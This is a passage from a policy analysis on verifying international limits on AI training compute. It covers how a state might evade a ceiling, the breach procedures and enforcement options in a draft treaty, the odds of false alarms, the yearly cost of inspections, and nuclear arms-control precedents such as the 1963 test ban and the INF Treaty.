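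That is reassuring for a rule aimed at the largest models, but much less so for a low ceiling, because the biggest of these runs had already used more than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. The companies behind the runs worked openly, but a government could use the same methods in secret.

Spreading training across groups of chips makes it less efficient. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect on the model as losing a third of the compute, according to Epoch AI. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site. The penalty may shrink, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that distributed training methods become more effective as models grow.

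Rahman estimates that networks of small sites could exceed limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that hardware costs would rise more than a thousandfold across that range. The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain because they are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. Rahman concludes that a chip registry, combined with whistleblower programs, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work, would make such networks detectable again.

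A scattered project also needs more chips than a single site would, so more of them have to be missing from the registry. It probably involves more people too, any of whom could reveal it. But searching for large buildings will not find it, and verifiers would have to track much smaller groups of chips.

### Capability gained after the main training run

A violator may not need a large training run if it can improve an existing model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a jump in performance when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several things changed at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning after pre-training and more computing per answer, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

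Some of this computing falls outside a training ceiling, because letting a finished model work longer on a problem counts as inference. Barnett points out that dangerous amounts of inference might still require large clusters, which verifiers would already be monitoring. But the link between total training compute and what a model can do is weakening.

Distilling a larger model into a smaller one can also save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a distilled version would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 1,000 H100s could train it in about nine days. The evidence that distillation would save this much today is weak, because it comes from one small, old model. Still, a violator could distill powerful models that are already available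 to download.

Scher and colleagues would set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. A site with 100 H100s would reach that limit in only 29 days and would have no distinctive outward signs.

A model that was dangerous just to run would be even harder to contain. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so verifiers would have to find extremely small sites.

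### Searching for the old stock

The chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten propose would partly solve the problem of hidden sites. Once it covers all new production, verifiers need only one thorough search, for older chips, when the agreement starts.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend focusing on chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to matter. Searching every building would also take inspectors into sites that run classified government networks and may contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction but expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a state that is trying to cheat.

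The answer depends on how many chips escape the first search. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly one million H100s might remain unaccounted for. A state that hid 1% of that number, or 10,000, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then two years from now 10,000 hidden H100s could do what would take 90,000 today.

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A registry started before negotiations on a ban would leave fewer unrecorded chips to search for.

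## What happens when a breach is found?

If a developer fails to report a training run in Europe, the Commission can demand information, impose a fine and keep the model off the market, and the company can challenge these decisions in court. The process may take years, but the Commission has authority over the company throughout. A company that breaks a ban could face similar treatment. Miotti and colleagues would let national regulators shut down training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies.

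Those powers are useless if the regulator's own government ordered the run. Other governments then have to stop the run before it finishes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement against major powers, and treats severe economic sanctions as the baseline.

### Stopping a 30-day run

The breakout time sets the deadline for a response. Suppose a forbidden run takes 30 days, roughly the time 10,000 H100s need to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors visit every 90 days. A government that knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and finish about two months before the next one. If it starts on a random day, there is a one in three chance that a visit falls within the run.

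A government can't plan around surprise visits, but they don't help much if they are rare. If visits come at random times and average one every 90 days, the chance of at least one during a 30-day training run is 1 − e^(−30/90), or 28%. Raising that to 95% would take a visit every ten days on average. A visit after the run might still uncover missing chip-days or a false log, but the model would already exist.

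Slower training runs give inspectors more chances to detect them. The 740-day run that Rahman considers possible under a strict treaty would span eight quarterly visits, but those visits help only if inspectors know about the site.

Governments also need time to settle what inspectors have found and to act on it. If a treaty allows 60 days for disputes, the procedure can end a month after a 30-day training run finishes, even if inspectors discover the run on its first day. With weekly visits, ten days for the dispute and a week for the response, the process would take at most 24 days, leaving six days before the run ends. Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters and having countermeasures ready in time.

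Permanent monitoring would shorten the first step. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors to monitor everything that happens inside a frontier lab. With auditors always present, a short training run could not go unnoticed between inspections, but a secret lab would have no auditors.

Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling AI chips and the industry that makes them. A breakout might then take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the breakout time stays short as long as the chips exist, but their draft leaves them in place so that people can keep using today's models. It relies instead on strong verification and political will.

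### How the Scher draft handles a suspected breach

Under the draft treaty, a state that suspects a breach notifies the accused state and the Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A state can also request an inspection without waiting for an explanation.

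If a state complains on day 10 of a 30-day run on 10,000 H100s and the council acts immediately after the explanation, inspectors could enter on day 16. Entry could come later, because Articles X and XI set no deadline for the council's decision. The host could use its 24 hours' notice to stop the run and delete records, but would struggle to remove the chips unnoticed. On 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about three days and finish before the explanation was due.

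The council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto, but the two leading AI powers might be less willing to join a council that can outvote them.

If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

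A member state may take Protective Actions without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking the rules to develop superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The council reviews the action, and other members promise not to retaliate.

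Letting one state act alone saves time and avoids the veto, but it also lets that state judge its own evidence. A government that had just lost a data center over a suspicion it considered false would probably not keep its promise.

A state could also leave the treaty openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions even after it leaves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data center took to build, so that members can leave in time if an outsider starts catching up. But a departing state that kept its chips could complete a 30-day training run soon after either notice period ended, so surrendering or disabling the hardware matters more than the length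 of the notice.

### Which responses would work in time?

Switching off the chips is the fastest response. At a monitored facility, inspectors could cut the power within hours if the host let them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options for making it harder to withdraw from the treaty, though their draft doesn't include them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or move important data centers to third countries, where other governments could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. The kill switches could presumably also stop a forbidden training run, but a hidden site wouldn't have one. Finke plans for a world in which states have no such control over each other's infrastructure, and expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

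Withholding chips and chip-making equipment would not stop a run in progress, because the violator already has the chips it needs. It would make later runs harder and limit how widely the violator could use the finished model. The threat also has to be believable, and a government that expects to regain its chip supply through bargaining has less reason to fear losing it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a tension in American policy between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

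In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. Washington could presumably use the same threat to uphold the deal.

Trade restrictions could put pressure on much more of the economy than chip controls. A government can announce them in a day, but the damage usually builds over months, so they would stop a 30-day training run only if the threat alone made Beijing back down. They would also hurt American companies, and Beijing might expect Washington to give up first. If the United States were the violator, China would need its own leverage.

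Sanctions have the same timing problem and a poor record against determined governments. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. Scher and Thiergart assume a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, so sanctions would have to cost it far more than that to change its mind.

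The other side can also resume its own AI development. In Gan's game, a country that discovers in time that the other has secretly advanced gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so the threat to restart is credible. Aarne and Petrie consider the ability to respond immediately an advantage of agreements that verify compliance without blocking the chips. They think blocking could be more stable if even a brief breach might give the violator a decisive advantage.

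Even a restart may come too late. In Gan's example, a follower that began cheating a year into the pause would catch up with the halted leader after 8.6 months. If the leader took six months to discover the breach and three more to restart, it would have fallen behind. Restarting also revives the race that the ban was supposed to end. A restart may satisfy a government that mainly fears losing its lead, but if the models themselves are the danger, a second forbidden program increases it.

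Military force could be quick enough if the attacker knew where the site was. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

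Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but a strike on a data center in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Each side might reasonably doubt that the other would take that risk. A threat of force is more credible against a smaller state, especially if Washington and Beijing agree on it.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that force would probably be unnecessary. If leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence would be for everyone, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to a treaty. This is plausible for governments that share the fear, but the prospect of conflict would do little to deter a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or expects to win before anyone can react.

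### A model that already exists

Once a training run has finished, the violator can copy the model file. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single disk. Inspectors could watch a government delete a forbidden model of that size, but they could not verify that the government had kept no other copy.

Other governments would therefore have to limit what the violator can do with the model. Taking away the violator's large clusters, as the Scher draft allows, would not prevent it from running a few copies of the model, but would make it much harder to run thousands at once, for example to carry out research.

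The verification system would also have to change if the model was dangerous just to run. Scher and colleagues add that governments would have to control the use of a model that could automate much of AI development, because it might find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Inspectors could then no longer accept "serving customers" as an explanation for 70% of a data center's chip-days. They would need to know which model was running and what it was doing.

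### When the alarm may be false

All these responses assume that a breach has really happened, but most alarms could be mistakes. Suppose verifiers monitor 10,000 sites, one of which is carrying out a forbidden run. Their method detects a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. On average, this gives:

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Chance that an alarm is real: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

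Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, because honest sites far outnumber violators. If all these sites were in one country and inspectors used the Scher draft's yearly quota of 20 challenge inspections on alarms chosen at random, they would have an 18% chance of visiting the violator.

Follow-up checks can quickly clear most honest sites. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates as the first, that errors are independent across checks, and that verifiers clear any site that passes a check.

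| Checks that flagged the site | Honest sites still under suspicion | Chance that the violator is still under suspicion | Chance that a remaining alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

To be independent, the checks have to use different kinds of evidence. If someone reading a power meter mistakes a climate model for AI training, a second power meter will probably lead to the same mistake. An inspector who counts the chips and reads the logs is more likely to get it right.

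Requiring three checks for greater certainty raises the chance that the violator escapes suspicion from 10% to 27%. If each check took a week, the three would also take up 21 days of a 30-day run.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

States could save time by deciding beforehand which findings justify which responses. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for dangerous capabilities. The two countries would agree on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use, and on which development steps to slow or pause when they appear.

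Rules for suspected breaches could match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm might justify a request for an explanation, and a second might justify an inspection and a temporary shutdown. States could reserve sanctions and force for findings that several independent checks support.

A temporary shutdown is a sensible response to uncertain evidence because it is reversible. An honest developer can resume training from the last saved version of the model and loses only a few days of computing. The Scher draft already requires such a shutdown for unexplained chips, but it is less clear about the evidence needed for force. Article XII requires "credible evidence" without specifying what makes evidence credible.

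Intelligence reports are particularly hard to handle. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from satellite images and documents supplied by member states, for example about undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran. But a government may lose its source if it reveals how it learned about a hidden site, and if it keeps the source secret, it has to ask its rivals to take its word.

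The draft makes this dilemma worse because its technical body must give both the United States and China all information relevant to compliance. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the details of a report could still reveal who wrote it. An American agency with an informant at a Chinese site would therefore have good reason to withhold the informant's report.

Under a reporting rule, a regulator would respond to 100 false alarms by sending about 100 companies a letter asking them to explain their figures. Most could answer with a few documents. If the regulator missed the one real offender, it could still examine the model the following year. It can therefore investigate even when the evidence is weak, whereas 100 false accusations between rival states could destroy a treaty banning training.

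## What does each kind of rule cost to verify?

Checking a reporting threshold costs perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while checking a training ceiling would probably cost billions. No training ceiling exists, so nobody has had to budget for verifying one, and most of the figures below are rough estimates based on a few sourced ones. In these figures, one euro equals one dollar, as in the IAEA's budget.

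### The cost of a reporting office

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Politis counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts there in 2027.

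A Commission financial statement from November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, sets aside €7.7 million in 2027 for 53 posts to supervise AI systems, or about €146,000 per post. At that rate, 71 people would cost about €10 million a year. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the office badly under-resourced and cites the organization Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At the same rate, 160 people would cost about €23 million a year.

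The EU AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so only a fraction of this money pays for checking compute. Ten people working full time on developers' compute figures would cost about €1.5 million.

The developers' own work is also cheap, because they mostly keep the necessary records anyway. If the notification for each model takes a month of work by an engineer whose full cost is $1 million a year, each one costs about $83,000, and 50 cost about $4 million. The testing and security duties that follow a notification cost far more, but developers would have those costs however the regulator checked their compute.

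### What nuclear and chemical inspectors cost

A ceiling would need an inspectorate, which can be compared with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The figures for the nuclear inspectors come from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and an IAEA summary of its work in 2024. The OPCW (2025) has also published its budget.

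| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Share for verification | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Workload | Over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations (2024) | 210 industry inspections approved for 2026 |

The IAEA's verification budget comes to about €57,000 per activity. The same calculation for the OPCW gives €158,000 per industry inspection, but this overstates the cost of an inspection because the budget also pays for other verification work.

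Staff account for 74% of the IAEA's operating budget, so an AI inspectorate's costs would depend heavily on pay. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, 4 to 37 times as much. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors and loses their experience because it makes them leave after seven years.

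An AI inspectorate would need machine-learning engineers for only some tasks. Counting chips and checking seals requires care and honesty more than exceptional technical skill. Looking for forged training logs would require engineers, and the inspectorate would have to compete for them with the companies it inspects.

### Inspector-days as the ceiling falls

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as a ceiling falls, because more parties can then break it. They give no figures, but a rough calculation is possible from the data-center counts cited earlier (around 1,000 sites above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW).

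Assume that four inspectors spend five days at each large site every quarter, and that two inspectors spend two days at each smaller one:

- Large site: 4 inspectors × 5 days × 4 visits = 80 inspector-days a year
- Smaller site: 2 inspectors × 2 days × 4 visits = 16 inspector-days a year

We also assume that an inspector spends 150 days a year on site and the rest on travel, reports, training and leave. Doubling salaries to cover travel, equipment and support staff gives about $250,000 per inspector at arms-control pay, or $1 million at the bottom of the machine-learning pay range.

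| Sites visited | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | Cost at arms-control pay | Cost at machine-learning pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 above 10 MW | 80,000 | 530 | $130 million | $530 million |
| 10,000 above 0.1 MW | 224,000 | 1,500 | $370 million | $1.5 billion |
| 30,000 above 0.1 MW | 544,000 | 3,600 | $910 million | $3.6 billion |

The 4,000 visits a year in the first row are ambitious but have a precedent, since the IAEA carries out nearly as many activities. At the IAEA's cost of €57,000 per activity, the visits would cost about €230 million a year. The last row would require 36 times as many inspectors as the OPCW has.

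The numbers may be too high, because many of these sites hold no AI chips and inspectors could stop visiting them after the first visit. They are too low if quarterly visits are too rare. A site with 100 H100s needs 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and would receive about three visits in that time, but a site with 1,000 needs 29 days and could finish between visits. Random visits every ten days on average would rarely miss a 29-day run, but would cost nine times as much, or between $7 billion and $28 billion a year for the 29,000 smaller sites in the last row.

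At large sites a training run can be over in days, so inspectors would have to live there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a precedent in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Keeping two people on duty around the clock at a site takes about ten employees. For 1,000 sites, that is 10,000 people, a hundred times the number of OPCW inspectors, and costs $2.5 billion a year. Covering 30,000 sites would take 300,000 people and $75 billion a year, and cost would then be a serious obstacle.

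### The budget for a training ceiling

Location checks by ping would cost very little. In the CSET simulations that Tavenner reports, they were at least as cost-effective as inspections. IAPS estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and the higher estimate mentioned earlier is at most $12.5 million a year. A registry would also need staff, and 100 people would cost about $25 million.

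Data center costs can be used to estimate the cost of trusted clusters, the secure machines on which verifiers re-run declared work. A one-gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) data center costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, re-running 0.1% of the work on the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would take 20 MW of trusted clusters, which would cost $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion to build. Spreading that construction cost over five years and adding running costs gives $160 million to $260 million a year.

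Controls built into chips would cost far more, even at the 5 to 10% of a chip's price that Aarne and Petrie hope for. The computing hardware for a 1 GW site costs $12 billion to $20 billion. If companies build 10 GW of AI data centers a year, the controls would add $6 billion to $20 billion a year. That pace of building seems a cautious assumption, since existing AI data centers already draw about 20 GW.

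Baker and colleagues warn that states may also have to replace existing chips that lack adequate security. Replacing all 20 GW of them at once would cost $240 billion to $400 billion. Waiting would be much cheaper because owners will replace most of them within several years anyway, but inspectors would have to guard the old chips until then.

The cost of intelligence work is a guess. States already own satellites and employ spies, so the $1 billion in the table covers only the extra analysts, images and informants that a ceiling would require. The figure doubles for the lower ceiling because smaller sites are harder to find.

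| Yearly cost | Reporting threshold | Ceiling, 1,000 large sites | Ceiling, 30,000 sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' calculations | $4 million | Small | Small | Estimate |
| Regulator's staff | $10 million to $23 million | Included below | Included below | Sourced staff numbers and cost per post |
| Registry and location checks | None | $25 million to $40 million | $25 million to $40 million | Location checks sourced; registry staff estimated |
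| Visiting inspectors | None | $130 million to $530 million | $0.9 billion to $3.6 billion | Estimate from sourced pay and site counts |
| Resident inspectors at large sites | None | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Estimate from sourced pay |
| Trusted clusters | None | $160 million to $260 million | $160 million to $260 million | Estimate from sourced building costs |
| Controls on new chips | None | $6 billion to $20 billion | $6 billion to $20 billion | Estimate from sourced hardware costs |
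| Extra intelligence | None | $1 billion | $2 billion | Guess |
| **Total** | **$14 million to $27 million** | **$10 billion to $24 billion** | **$12 billion to $28 billion** | |

Chip controls account for most of the cost of verifying a ceiling in both cases. Without them, the cost falls to about $4 billion for 1,000 sites and $6 billion to $8 billion for 30,000, though verifiers might need more people on site.

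### Is money the obstacle?

Building 10 GW of data centers a year costs $350 billion to $600 billion. Verifying a ceiling at 1,000 large sites would add about 3 or 4% to that, while verifying a reporting threshold adds less than 0.01%. Verifying either version of the ceiling for a year would cost less than building one 1 GW data center.

A strict ceiling would also make companies build less, so the cost of verification would equal a larger share of construction spending. But even if that spending fell by three quarters, the $4 billion version without chip controls would cost less than 5% of what remained.

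Verification could also have economic benefits. IAPS argues that location checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use their chips might let American companies sell more chips abroad.

The industry could afford these sums, but governments don't reliably pay even small bills for inspections. The IAEA's members kept its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, without the 3.8% increase needed to cover rising prices. In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid that year's contributions, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. At the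 OPCW, 32 member states are behind on their payments.

A treaty body for AI would be safer funded by a fee on chip sales than by yearly contributions, because a government that wanted fewer inspections could get them by paying its contribution late.

### Secrets, stoppages and surveillance

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A reporting threshold carries little of this risk, because a notification contains a compute figure and the method used to estimate it. The Commission can demand source code and weights, but it must request them from a particular company, and it is not a military rival of that company.

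Under a compute ceiling, inspectors would learn the size and workload of a rival's large data centers, including those that armed forces use. If a company's weights leaked, it could lose the product of a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a loss that no verification budget includes.

Ordinary users' data could be exposed as well. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the owner of a data center with their gateway would store the full content of its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot company, that means everything its customers type and every answer they receive. A government with power over the company could demand those records for purposes unrelated to the agreement.

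Baker and colleagues propose to protect people partly by verifying only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP makes it hard to keep verification that narrow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so inspectors would also enter universities, hospitals and small firms.

The cost of interrupted work is easier to estimate. If the owner of a 1 GW site writes it off over five years, the site costs about $22 million to $36 million a day, including running costs. Shutting it down for a week over a false alarm would waste $150 million to $250 million. That is more than the cost of inspecting 1,000 sites every quarter for a year, with inspectors paid at arms-control rates.

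Delay may be the hardest part of verification to reduce with money. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they examined still needed years of research, and that some of this work cannot be sped up by doing more of it in parallel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical inspectors' protocols from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep rewriting its procedures.

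This suggests that the financial cost is a minor problem. A state could pay 3 or 4% more for its data centers without much trouble, but would find it far harder to let a rival's inspectors live in them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, so their fairly optimistic view of monitoring known sites concerns only what is technically possible.

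### Can new techniques reduce these costs?

Scher and Thiergart emphasize that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who can enter a building and count its chips do not need secure chips that report their own location. States could therefore start verifying early and accept highly intrusive inspections, or wait for devices that require fewer inspectors on site.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They propose a similar approach for AI, in which inspectorates would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services, and visit sites mainly to investigate anomalies and check the largest facilities. If cameras and sensors replaced four fifths of the resident inspectors, the yearly cost for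 1,000 sites would fall by $2 billion.

Exposing less confidential information would matter more. The method proposed by Kimpson and colleagues needs only a power meter outside the chips, which shows how busy the site is but reveals nothing about a model's weights or code. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration version of their gateway to be cheap, and they want the design to work in existing data centers with 100,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable monitoring would make governments more willing to join, because permitted work could continue where inspectors would otherwise have to cut the power.

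These hopes are reasonable for known data centers, but most of the equipment has not yet been shown to work against a government that is trying to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The current prototype still falls well short of that.

None of these devices would make the search for hidden sites less intrusive, and that search widens as the ceiling falls.

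## Which kind of rule can rival states credibly agree on?

Rival states have previously had to decide how much inspection to accept in exchange for a ban. Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They failed mainly because they couldn't agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests that other countries could detect without entering the testing country's territory.

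### Three inspections or seven

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the test ban talks began with a technical study. Experts who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

Underground tests were hard to verify because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and for years its standard proposal was 20 visits a year. This was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year.

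Moscow offered three visits, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again at the end of 1962. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, according to a chronology in Time. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if both sides could agree on how the visits would work.

Part of the dispute came from confusion over what an American negotiator had offered in two informal conversations held without an interpreter. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, reports that the Soviets believed he had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted he had said eight to ten.

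Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. If one of the 100 tremors was a secret test and inspectors picked sites at random, seven visits would have a 7% chance of finding it and three visits a 3% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 53% and 27%. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would have made detection close to certain.

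The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a reason to refuse inspections even if he never meant to cheat. He wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Within ten days they agreed on a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea.

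### How far the comparison with compute goes

Other states can see very large data centers, just as they could see nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify, like an underground test, because it looks like a hotel or a hospital from outside. If negotiators could not agree on inspections, they might ban only the visible data centers, as earlier negotiators did with nuclear tests.

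The test ban talks also show that wrong technical estimates can complicate negotiations. In 1959 new American data suggested that the Geneva experts had greatly understated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that the data turned out to be wrong, but only after complicating the talks. The estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW could also prove wrong.

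States can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from abroad because it releases radioactive material and sound waves that cross borders, but a training run produces no such evidence. A satellite can show that a data center exists and is using power, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. So no limit on training compute, however high, could be checked entirely from outside.

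The closest equivalent of the 1963 treaty would be a limit on the size of data centers, whatever they compute. Aguirre's proposed limit on processing speed, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, is roughly this kind of rule. Satellites could find most violations, but the United States would have to break up existing sites, since Colossus 2 is about 11 times the limit.

A country that wants better warheads usually has to test repeatedly, so even if the chance of detecting any one test is modest, the overall chance of detection grows with each test. Training a forbidden AI model may take only one successful run, so monitors may have only one chance to detect it.

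Daley also argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. But if a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no comparable reason for restraint.

### Why Moscow accepted inspectors in 1987

Twenty-four years after Khrushchev refused a single visit, the Soviet Union accepted many under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The treaty set a quota of 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

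In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and the Soviets surprised them by accepting. The final treaty was narrower, allowing short-notice inspections only at sites it listed.

The Soviet Union accepted inspections chiefly because it wanted the treaty. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so the Soviet military supported getting rid of them. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also hoped that a quick success would lead to a 50% cut in long-range weapons. He gave up 239 modern missiles to get agreement, although Moscow maintained that their range was too short for the treaty to cover, and his own officers criticized him heavily for it.

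The rule was also easy to check. Once a class of missile is banned completely, any missile of that class that an inspector finds is a violation, whatever its owner uses it for. An AI chip may be training a forbidden model, forecasting the weather or serving paying customers, so an inspector would also have to find out how it is being used.

In the INF talks, once the Soviets became willing to open up to inspection, they offered a deeper verification system than the Americans were prepared to accept. A compute agreement could meet the same reluctance, since a government may be more eager to inspect its rival than to be inspected itself. Most AI compute appears to be in the United States, so American companies and agencies would receive a great many Chinese inspectors.

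The treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States announced its withdrawal. Inspections had let the parties check compliance for years, but they could not make either side want to keep the treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No comparable negotiation on compute has begun. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for serious AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls it an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

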